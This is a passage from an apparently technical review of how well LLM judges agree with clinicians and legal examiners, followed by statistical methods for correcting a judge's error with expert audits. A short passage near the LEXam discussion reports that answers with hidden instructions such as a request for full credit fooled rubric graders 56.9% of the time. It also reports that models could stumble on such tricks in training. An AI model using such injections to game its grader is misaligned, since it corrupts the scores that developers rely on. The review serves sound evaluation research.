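The judges do at least as well as a clinician at deciding whether a fact is present or a statement is accurate, but worse at deciding whether something is missing. In the last row, the clinicians also agree little with each other, which partly explains the judges' shortfall.

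Comparing an automated judge with a clinician is fair only if both are scored against the same reference. A consensus is less noisy than one person's opinion, so any competent rater will tend to agree with it more. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians mark short answers to German exam-style questions. The physicians' average kappa was 0.61 with one another and 0.71 with the consensus of the other nine. The best judge scored 0.69, so it would have looked better than a physician if Philipp and colleagues had compared it with the 0.61.

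Results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges on five clinical reasoning tasks. On three tasks, the best judge's agreement with physicians matched or slightly exceeded physicians' agreement with each other (82% against 77%, 91% against 88%, and 68% against 67%). Its agreement was lower on difficult published diagnoses (87% against 92%) and treatment decisions (84% against 95%). The best judge varied by task. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of responses, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. Without physicians' scores, a developer could easily have picked one of the two judges with low agreement.

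### Essential gaps missed and minor ones flagged

The most detailed study of judges' errors also looks at completeness, where the eye-care judge fell short. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three judges (Llama 3.3-70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini) could find medical answers that left out something important. The study used three kinds of rubric, from a simple three-point scale to a checklist for each question.

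One dataset contained 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed what each answer omitted and how harmful each omission was, and 34% of the answers had at least one omission of moderate severity or worse. The judges' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On 1,281 HealthBench conversations, the AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. This range excludes a checklist test that DeLucia and colleagues considered circular.

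Clinicians would still have had to review 90% to 92% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they had picked answers at random. Showing the judges examples made them flag more answers but did not make them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones.

The HealthBench half of this evidence is weaker. GPT-4.1, rather than a clinician, checked each answer against the clinicians' criteria, and answers that met fewer than 75% of them counted as incomplete. HealthBench supplies these answers as "ideal", yet 77% failed, so the cut-off may have been too strict. The other dataset has clinicians' own labels, and the judges did worse on it.

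DeLucia and colleagues then compared the judges' reasons with the clinicians'. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge named the clinician's main concern in only 24.6% of cases. Their concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. The measure was lenient because a judge got full credit for naming the clinician's concern, however many others it also named.

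In one example, a pregnant woman asks about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer did not warn her about weights falling on her abdomen. The judge flagged that it did not say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Some obstetricians might think the judge's points at least as important. It is hard to know how bad 24.6% is without knowing how often two clinicians would name the same omission. GPT-5 Mini also did the matching, so some mismatches may be matching errors.

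When the verdicts differed, the judges made two main kinds of error:

- Flagging minor gaps. When a judge called an answer incomplete and the clinician did not, the judge was usually objecting to something non-essential. This accounted for 50% to 81% of such cases, depending on the rubric, and the share was highest for the checklist.
- Missing essential gaps. When a judge passed an answer that the clinician called incomplete, it usually showed no awareness of the missing item. This accounted for 49% to 77% of such cases.

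With the simplest rubric, the judge had overlooked the gap in 77% of the answers it wrongly passed. Examples cut that share to 50%, but the share in which the judge noticed the gap and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 points. The skill missing in those cases resembles the first of the six kinds of expert judgment, knowing which omission matters. The judges could learn to look for omissions more easily than to judge their importance.

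None of these judges was a leading model in 2026, but larger models also seem too lenient when information is missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges (GPT-5.5, Grok, and versions of Claude Opus and Gemini) and two clinicians decided whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the answers, while the judges approved between 66% and 84%. GPT-5.5 approved 16 answers that the clinicians rejected and rejected only one that they approved.

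However, the other clinician approved 70% of the answers, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that. The two clinicians differed from each other as much as clinicians and judges often did. With 50 answers and two clinicians, the study gives good evidence that GPT-5.5 was too lenient, but much weaker evidence about the other judges.

### Style taken for substance

A judge can also pass a wrong answer because it is well written. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 40 rare diagnostic cases. Clinicians prepared five versions of each case, removing more of the important clues each time, and two models wrote their reasoning and a final diagnosis for every version. Experts scored the results with high consistency (an intraclass correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect).

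Ajmal M. and colleagues then collected 142 outputs that the experts had scored 0.25 or lower out of 1 and gave them to four judges. An output counted as approved if the judge scored it 0.75 or higher. Each judge had the full case, the experts' rubric and the correct diagnosis.

| Judge | Valid verdicts | Failed outputs approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 138 | 138 | 100% |
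| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

In one case the reasoning included clues to pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. The automated judges gave the response full marks and the experts gave it zero. The judges had been given the correct diagnosis, so the lack of a reference answer can't explain their error. Fluent reasoning that contained the right clues seems to have been enough for full marks.

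The results don't show how often the judges approved good outputs, so J is unknown for most judges. If GPT-4o-mini approved 90% of good outputs, its J would be a usable 0.42. HuatuoGPT-o1 approved every bad output, so its J can't be above zero. These two models had also written the outputs being judged. All four judges are small or old, so their approval rates shouldn't be applied to leading models.

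Length is another aspect of style, and the larger models differ greatly in how much they reward it. Williams and colleagues had five model judges and six clinicians rate about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.2 for the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.1, and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer answers may sometimes deserve more credit, but the clinicians gave them much less than Claude and Gemini did. All the judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content. A strong preference for length is therefore a fault of particular models, and developers can test for it.

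Some judges also favor their own answers, perhaps because the style is familiar. Philipp and colleagues tested five judges for this bias, and four passed their own model's answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Buckley and colleagues found no consistent self-preference in their three leading judges.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities, including accuracy and clinical utility. When GPT-5.5 was the judge, it strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. A preference for longer answers can't explain this, since GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in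 83% of comparisons.

Feng and colleagues compared the judges' rankings with the physicians' using a rank correlation averaged over the five qualities. Four systems form six pairs, or 30 across the five qualities. The averages imply that Gemini put 22 of the 30 in the physicians' order, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12, while guessing would get about 15. The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. Some of the other pairs had no clear order, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate. The physicians agreed with each other on 74% to 77% of comparisons, with kappas between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on the fifth. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, which is more of a concern for its own first place than for the judges' results.

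*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a study by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), more than 400 physicians rated models' work on real cases substantially differently than AI evaluators did.

### Verdicts that judges rarely give

Philipp and colleagues let raters abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and two of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The two smallest models abstained on 4% to 6% of answers, but barely more often on hard questions than on easy ones.

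A judge may have less need to abstain than a physician, who might be a neurologist looking at a question about skin disease. The judges' high agreement doesn't show whether this is true, because the kappas exclude every answer on which the judge abstained and so don't count abstaining when unsure as a success. An automated grader that never abstains also gives a developer no list of doubtful cases to send to a doctor. This problem persists in recent models, although those tested here were smaller versions running with little or no reasoning.

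Judges can overlook a whole category in the same way. In *SycoEval-EM*, the majority of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether the model gave in to the patient in 95 conversations. But the clinicians labeled 5% and 11% of the conversations as "avoidance", a label the judges' majority never chose. The judges called 56% of the conversations appropriate refusals, compared with 50% and 44% for the clinicians. A developer who looked only at agreement on whether the model gave in would have missed these differences.

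In the Rwandan study, nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, meaning they found none. The clinicians saw some bias but disagreed about where. They may not have been right, but a judge that gives every answer the same score provides no information about which answers are more biased.

### What pooling and calibration can fix

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several. The ten models in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* did substantially better together than any of them did alone. Elsewhere pooling has helped little:

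- In the Rwandan study, Claude Opus 4.1 matched the clinicians on four of eleven criteria, and the best weighted combination of judges matched them on five.
- The best combination that Philipp and colleagues found improved on the best single judge's kappa by 0.001.
- For replies to users with psychosis, the vote reached 0.74, while Gemini alone reached 0.75.
- In Feng and colleagues' study, the combined judges put about 14 of the 30 pairs in the physicians' order, worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

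The reason is probably that voting doesn't remove mistakes the judges share, such as grading an answer leniently when the model should have asked for more information. Shared mistakes limit a policy's majority vote in the same way.

Calibrating a judge against physicians' scores works better, but not for every criterion. Bokov and colleagues searched for short additional instructions that would bring GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of second opinions closer to physicians' ratings on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the best instruction for each criterion and tested it on separate cases. The average error fell from 1.22 points to 0.63 for factual grounding and from 0.89 to 0.50 for management, but rose slightly for safety, from 1.00 to 1.07. On this scale, 1 means a major deficiency and 2 means mostly adequate, so a judge that is off by one point can rate a second opinion with a major safety deficiency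 as mostly adequate.

Buckley and colleagues trained the judge itself, a fairly small open model called Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five tasks, and on three of them it reached the level of agreement between physicians. On the difficult published diagnoses, agreement rose from 82% to 92%. Showing the model scored examples in its prompt instead gave inconsistent results and lowered agreement on one task from 76% to 67%. A few dozen expert-scored cases can therefore help more than using a much larger judge, though *Estimating a grader's error* from so few cases is a separate problem.

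But a judge trained on physicians' scores also inherits the weaknesses of their rubric. Buckley and colleagues used the trained judge to score GPT-5 when it had seen only the beginning of a case. After reading about 40 words of a typical 1,080, GPT-5 included the published diagnosis among ten suggestions in 42% of cases but ranked it first in only 12%. With a similarly short opening, it earned at least 80% of the points on all four cases that used the 19-point rubric. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses as well as clinical reasoning. If so, a judge that matched physicians' scores more closely would still give points for the guesses.

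## Automated graders checked against lawyers and examiners

A medical grader can often compare an answer with a confirmed diagnosis or a recommended treatment, but in law two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and both do good work. Researchers have tested automated legal graders mainly on exams, where an examiner has to give such work a numerical score. Nagl's review, whose literature search ended in October 2026, lists 19 tests of these graders.

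### Why a legal answer resists a key

In an invented law exam question, a statute gives the buyer of a defective machine two years from delivery to sue. The machine arrived on 1 March 2023, the seller finished installing it on 1 June 2023, and the buyer sued on 15 April 2025. In the model solution, delivery includes installation, so the buyer had until 1 June 2025 and sued in time. The solution then calculates the damages. The exam gives 4 points for deciding when the two years began, 2 for working out whether the suit was in time, and 4 for the damages.

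Anna argues, with good reasons, that delivery means arrival. On her view, the two years ended on 1 March 2025, so the suit is too late and the buyer gets nothing. Ben counts from the day the parties signed the contract, 1 February 2023, although the statute's wording rules out that starting point. He then correctly concludes that the suit is too late on his dates. If the answer key is "in time" and an amount of damages, both students get zero, and a reward based on it would treat their answers as equally bad.

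An examiner would tell them apart. Anna's solution is defensible, so under German examination law the examiner may not mark it wrong, and she earns the first 6 points. Her total is harder to settle because the question of damages doesn't arise in her solution. Scoring her 6 out of 10 would penalize her for a legitimate approach, but 6 out of 6 would give her full marks for a shorter answer. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases.

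Ben loses 4 points for his one real mistake. His conclusion about the deadline is wrong only because of that mistake, so it counts as a follow-on error and he keeps the 2 points for working it out. If he had also counted three years instead of two, that would be a new error and he would lose those 2 points too. The examiner decides how heavily to weigh the first mistake, given that it also meant he didn't have to calculate damages.

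A rubric can be fair to both students if its writer anticipated their approaches. It also needs a rule for cardinal errors, which should fail an answer regardless of what else it gets right. In medicine, prescribing methotrexate daily instead of weekly might be such an error. Examiners disagree about which legal errors are cardinal.

Nagl found no study that had deliberately tested an automated legal grader on answers with alternative routes or follow-on errors. The available evidence comes from comparing automated grades with examiners' grades, which doesn't separate these problems from ordinary disagreement.

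### How far examiners disagree

Ordinary disagreement among graders is common. In an experiment by Clemens Hufeld that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 answers to a German mock exam, with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass.

That range overstates how far apart the graders usually were, because it compares only the highest and lowest of about 15 grades. If the grades are roughly normally distributed, a range of 6.47 implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points on average. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42% of grades in the same experiment fell within one point of the answer's average, which fits this estimate. A two-point difference can still decide whether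 a weak candidate passes.

A point scheme helps graders agree. In a public-law mock exam that Nagl describes, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a scheme and 2.94 among those with one. An automated judge that differs from one examiner by two points may therefore be doing no worse than another examiner would. Its errors matter most when they are larger than that or always in the same direction.

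### Near-full marks for three failed judgments

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, found much larger errors. They had three models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from a set of facts. The official examining committee graded the models' drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

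| Draft by | Grader | Use of legal provisions (of 30) | Analysis of facts (of 30) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Committee | 0 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 28 | 27 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Committee | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 28 | 27 | 90 |
| Bielik (a Polish model) | Committee | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Bielik (a Polish model) | GPT-4o | 28 | 25 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, and the committee found cardinal errors that would have disqualified all three drafts at any score. The eight criteria GPT-4o applied included no separate rule for such errors, but that cannot explain most of the gap, because the committee gave very low marks on the same criteria before any disqualification. According to the committee, Claude's draft cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1's draft invented a legal problem. On language, where the drafts were good, GPT-4o and the committee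 differed by only a point for the two stronger drafts.

The high totals alone would do little harm in GRPO training, where only differences between answers count. A judge like this one is a poor reward because it leaves so little room for improvement. A draft that applied the right law could earn at most 2 more points for legal provisions than one that cited imaginary articles, while GPT-4o's scores for formal structure differed by 3 points between the best and worst drafts. The policy would therefore have more to gain from improving a draft's formal structure, such as its headings, than from finding the right statute.

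The test used three drafts and one judge, a model that is now old. The committee also knew that AI had written the drafts, which may have made its members harsher. They denied this, saying the drafts were far worse than any human candidate's. Expectations could certainly lower a mark for logic or clarity, but citing a nonexistent article is an error whoever wrote the draft.

### A strict reading that no judge reproduced

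*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case with no single right grade, unlike the Polish exam, where the judge was wrong. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam answers, five for each of three questions. All the graders worked from the question, the official answer, the candidate's answer and the grading regulation.

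The graders mostly agreed, except on three answers to a question about company directors. These answers reached the right conclusion about a contract but did not name Section 1023/1 of the Thai code, a good-faith exception that decides the issue. The regulation gives 0 or 1 point to a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning. It doesn't specify which range applies when an answer doesn't name the decisive provision.

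| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these answers an average of at least 5, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as in or near the majority's range. That cut-off is fairly loose, since the majority's range was 6 to 8, but 16 of the averages fell within that range. Three more judges fell between the majority's reading and Examiner A's stricter one. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to Examiner A, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but its grades on the other answers were erratic, so no judge took the strict view consistently.

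The three judge models in the table mentioned the missing provision in all nine of their explanations but still treated the reasoning as acceptable or good. They disagreed with Examiner A about how much the omission mattered. The medical judges that dismissed an omission as unimportant disagreed with clinicians in the same way.

A developer could easily miss this. Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with a panel's average, and that average leans toward whatever view two of the three examiners share. A judge that shared Examiner A's view would look inaccurate and be dropped. High agreement among the judges would then seem reassuring. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles several graders, the three leading models scored 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73.

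How much this matters depends on whether Examiner A's reading is a considered view or just harsh grading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat it as legitimate, since the regulation allows it. But it is one person's view of three answers to one question, and that examiner also graded slightly lower elsewhere. The examiners never discussed the answers, so nobody knows whether A would have persuaded the others or given way. An exam board or law firm that holds the strict view could add a sentence about missing provisions to its rubric, but only if it first noticed that its automated judge was grading the other way.

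Two smaller models showed faults that would directly weaken a reward. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, which would leave many answers to the same question tied. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high scores whenever the conclusion was right, even when it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its explanation.

### A general question about correctness

The Polish and Thai judges were given an official solution. Without one, a developer might ask a model whether a legal answer is correct. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tried this on questions about contracts in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*. Their generic judge received the contract, the question and another model's answer. According to Nagl, the judge's scores correlated with those of legal experts at only 0.02 to 0.08.

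Enguehard and colleagues then built a judge around the way that four lawyers said they review an answer. It splits the answer into separate assertions, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists anything important that is missing. The correctness score is the share of assertions that are right, leaving out the irrelevant ones:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

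Nagl reports that this score correlated with the experts' scores at 0.26 on the company's own contracts and 0.70 on a public set. Splitting the answer also raised agreement between the experts on correctness from 0.77 to 0.88.

Neither the near-zero result nor the 0.70 is very reliable. Typically, more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so nearly all the scores were the same and a few answers determined the correlation. To get enough errors in the public set, Enguehard and colleagues added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the original 150. The 0.70 may therefore mostly show that the method can find planted mistakes.

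The relevance scores, which varied more between answers, show the same pattern. The new method correlated with the experts at 0.37 and 0.35 on the two sets, while two generic judges ranged from −0.13 to 0.08. On the public set, though, both generic judges matched the experts' exact score more often than the new method did. They gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which many of the answers deserved. A policy trained on such scores would learn almost nothing, even though the scores would rarely be far wrong.

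### Where judges match examiners

Automated graders do far better when they have material written for the task. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade students' solutions to two German cases, one in public law and one in criminal law. They varied whether the model received a sample solution, a grading scheme, both or neither. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a grade four points off counts sixteen times as much as a grade one point off.

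Nagl reports that the best result with both documents was 0.91 in public law, the same as the agreement between the instructor and assistants who used his scheme. In criminal law, it was 0.60. With neither document, the figures were 0.58 in public law and 0.31 in criminal law.

The public-law result is excellent, but it comes from 16 scripts on one case, and picking the best of 27 models on so few scripts is bound to overstate the winner's performance somewhat. The instructor also wrote the exam, the sample solution and the scheme, and his grades were the reference. The judge therefore learned to apply one examiner's standard from his own documents. This is less impressive than general legal judgment, but it is exactly what a university would want from a grading assistant.

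The lower score in criminal law may not mean that the subject is harder for machines to grade. The 71 criminal-law scripts were take-home papers about four times as long as the public-law exams. Research assistants had graded them, and a legal expert wrote the grading scheme for the experiment from the instructor's guidance. Al Zubaer and colleagues caution that this scheme may not reflect the weights the instructor intended. Nobody measured how well human graders agree on these papers, so the score of 0.60 could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

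Combining several open models improved agreement by up to 0.15 over the best single model, a much larger gain than pooling brought in most of the medical studies. More guidance did not always help, since adding the same documents lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders.

Other results that Nagl collected are also encouraging:

- On four exams at American law schools, with 205 student scripts, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not.
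- On LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, a judge with the professor's reference answer passed a test of whether it could replace one of three experts. The experts' own agreement was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.49.
- On Legal Research Bench, which covers American legal research, judges applying attorneys' yes-or-no criteria agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73. Individual attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64, though here too the judges had the advantage of being compared with a majority.

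A judge that agrees with experts on a fixed set of answers may not stay reliable once a model is optimized to raise its scores. Nagl describes an experiment on LEXam in which researchers tuned an answering model's prompts to score higher with a particular judge. Prompts tuned against a strict judge exploited features specific to that judge and worked less well with others, while prompts tuned against a lenient judge transferred better. Outside law, attacks that hid instructions in an answer, such as a request for full credit, succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time. A model could find a similar trick by chance during training.

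### Human-written and model-written answers

Nagl and colleagues' benchmark BenGER is the most informative test for training purposes because it compares how the same automated grader performs on answers by people and by models. Its 15 exam tasks each have a reference solution. For each task, experts graded one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using it and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. The person who wrote the task also graded it, but not blind.

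The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored ten general qualities of legal work against the reference solution. Its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three blind reviewers' grades and differed from that average by a mean of 10.8 points out of 100. The reviewers' highest and lowest grades were typically 23.9 points apart. If their errors are roughly normal, an additional human reviewer would differ from the average by about 13 points, so the judge did at least as well as another reviewer probably would have.

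Compared with the reviewers, the judge gave slightly too little credit to answers that shared a lot of the reference solution's wording, so it was not simply rewarding answers that sounded like the reference. But its disagreements with the reviewers were concentrated on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference solution's, as Anna's was.

Nagl and colleagues then applied a substitution test. In one version, they treated the task author's grade as correct. For each of the five blind reviewers, the test compares how often the judge and the reviewer come closer to that grade, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the reviewers.

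It did so against three of the five on solutions written by people, with or without AI, and passed. It did so against none of the five on solutions written by models.

A judge used as a reward scores only model-written answers. A developer who had validated this judge on students' exams, the obvious material to use, would have had good evidence only of how well it grades students' answers.

The failure is probably less stark than it looks. The test counts the judge as a match for a reviewer only when the result is statistically significant, so small samples make the judge less likely to pass. The average reviewer graded only 9 of the 15 model-written solutions and 18 of the 30 human-written ones. Small sample size alone could explain some of the drop from three to zero. The pass is also uncertain, since Nagl and colleagues say that five reviewers are too few to establish it.

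The decline appears real but smaller on other measures. The judge's correlation with the reviewers fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on model-written ones. The correlation on whether the result was right fell from 0.76 to 0.62, and the judge also agreed less with the reviewers on issue spotting and legal knowledge. The substitution score dropped for all six judges tested, including those from other companies, so quirks of GPT-5.4-mini can't fully explain the decline.

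One likely reason is that confident legal prose is weaker evidence of legal knowledge when it comes from a model. A student who writes that way usually knows some law, but a model can write that way about the wrong statute. This happened in the Polish exam, where the drafts looked authentic enough to mislead even the committee at first. An automated judge that had learned from human writing to associate fluent prose with quality would be misled too.

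Still, models also wrote the answers in LEXam and Legal Research Bench, and judges did well on both. LEXam's judge had a professor's reference answer, and Legal Research Bench's judges had criteria for each question. BenGER's judge also had a reference solution but scored answers on general qualities. More specific criteria might therefore close the gap, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

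The reliability of automated graders affects how to read model scores as well as rewards. BenGER's judge passed at least 93% of the solutions that each of three leading models wrote for the 15 tasks, compared with 52% of those by people working without AI. On average, the judge was as strict as the reviewers, so the models' lead is probably real. But the individual grades come from the setting where the judge was least reliable.

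### Training on legal rewards

Su and colleagues' training included many law questions, but their short reference answers could not reward the reasoning of a legal opinion.

Scale, a company that supplies data for training AI, reports using GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to analyze court cases, with 51 cases as training data. A judge model gave each analysis one overall score, using the court's actual decision and a rubric of 7 to 20 items covering such things as the relevant statute, the facts and common mistakes. On held-out cases, the trained model named the winning side 79.5% of the time, compared with 71.8% before training and 76.9% for the much larger GPT-4.1.

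Scale says the test had 41 cases, but the published percentages fit 39. On that count, the model got 28 right before training and 31 after, a gain small enough that it could easily be chance. The score also measures only whether the model got the winner right. Scale reports no review of the analyses by lawyers, so the run provides no evidence on whether the rubric achieved its purpose of improving the reasoning.

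The rubric can also, again, penalize a defensible answer. In one example, a company that counts stock for shops argues that its work is tax-exempt data processing. The court disagreed, and the rubric gives points for identifying that ruling and explaining that the "true object" of the service was counting. A well-argued case for the company would lose those points. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict court rulings, but it would be poor training for a model that has to help the company's lawyer, who must make the best case for the company even though it may lose.

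### What lawyers find when they read the answers

Lawyers' comments on answers from models not trained on a legal reward of this kind suggest what models would have to learn from such a reward. In the Thai study, examiners graded eight models' exam papers mixed in with those of 42 students, without knowing that any model had taken part. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the students 12.0. The models did worst on a question that required distinguishing partners' obligations to one another from their liability to outsiders. Three of the eight scored zero or one on it.

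In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), seven members of a law faculty, one for each subject, graded 189 answers by three older models. The answers averaged 25.6 out of 100; a real candidate who scores below 25 fails outright. None was excellent, and about one in seven was adequate or good. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent the answers mentioned, and found that about 15% of the references to laws and 67% of the references to precedents were false.

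The graders' comments are more useful here than the scores because Choi and colleagues tried two kinds of help, first giving the models sample answers and then adding the relevant statutes. The table shows how often graders made each complaint among the answers they commented on.

| Complaint | No help | Sample answers | Sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format, such as fragments in bullet points | 28% | 6% | 6% |
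| Weak application of the law to the facts | 36% | 31% | 28% |

Sample answers nearly eliminated the complaints about format. Adding the statutes halved the complaints about missing or incorrect laws, from 34% to 17%. Neither did much to reduce complaints about how the law was applied to the facts. The small decline in those complaints could be due to chance, since each column has only 32 to 36 commented answers.

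Automated grading could probably catch most of the false citations, because a program can look up whether a precedent exists and an automated judge can compare a quotation with its source. Applying the law to the facts is harder to reward. Grading it requires noticing, for instance, that a machine stood uninstalled for three months and seeing why that might matter to a deadline. Someone who has read the case closely can write a criterion for this, but every new set of facts needs a new criterion.

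## Estimating a grader's error from a small expert sample

BenGER's judge did well on human-written exam answers and worse on model-written ones, so a developer has to measure a judge's error on the answers it is grading. Experts can't read all of those answers, but they can check a random sample of a few hundred. Survey statisticians worked out long ago how to combine a small accurate sample, like the experts' grades, with a large inaccurate one, like the judge's.

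### Correcting the average with random audits

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted this idea to machine-learning models. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) averages the machine's grades over everything, then adds the average difference between the experts' grades and the machine's in the audited sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j)$$

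Here $f$ is the machine's grade, $Y$ is the expert's grade, $N$ is the number of answers graded only by the machine, and $n$ is the number audited. The second term estimates the machine's bias and removes it, so the result is right on average however bad the machine is. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

Machine grades are cheap, so $N$ is usually large and the second term is tiny. The margin then depends on how much the difference between expert and machine grades varies and on the number of audits.

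Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and experts audit 200 more drawn at random from the same source (the numbers are invented):

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The judge wrongly passed 32 of the 200 answers the experts graded, or 16%, and wrongly failed 8, or 4%. The average difference between the experts' verdicts and the judge's is therefore 4% − 16% = −12%, which gives a corrected pass rate of 68%. Each difference is −1, 0 or +1, and their variance is 0.16 + 0.04 − 0.12² = 0.186, which gives a margin of 6.0 percentage points. The experts' 200 verdicts alone would also have given an estimate of 68%, with a margin of 6.5 points, so adding the 10,000 machine grades reduced the margin by only half a point.

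A better judge reduces the margin of error much more. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of all answers and wrongly fails 1%, the corrected rate is 76% and the margin is 3.4 points, compared with 5.9 for the 200 audits alone. Getting 3.4 points from audits alone would take about 590 of them. With the weaker judge, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 230 audits alone.

PPI assumes nothing about how the judge works, but the audited answers must be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the rest. The judge must also be independent of the audits. A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge matches the 200 expert verdicts can't use those verdicts to measure its error. The cases that Buckley and colleagues used to train their judge can't be used to measure its error either.

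### How much expert time a judge can save

A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. If experts had also passed 8% of all answers that the weaker judge failed, instead of 4%, the margin would have been 6.7 points with the judge and 6.2 without it. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine's grades a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{audited}})$$

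Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the experts' average alone. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the two sets of grades correlate. For the weaker judge in the table it is about 0.59, which reduces the margin from 6.0 points to 5.6.

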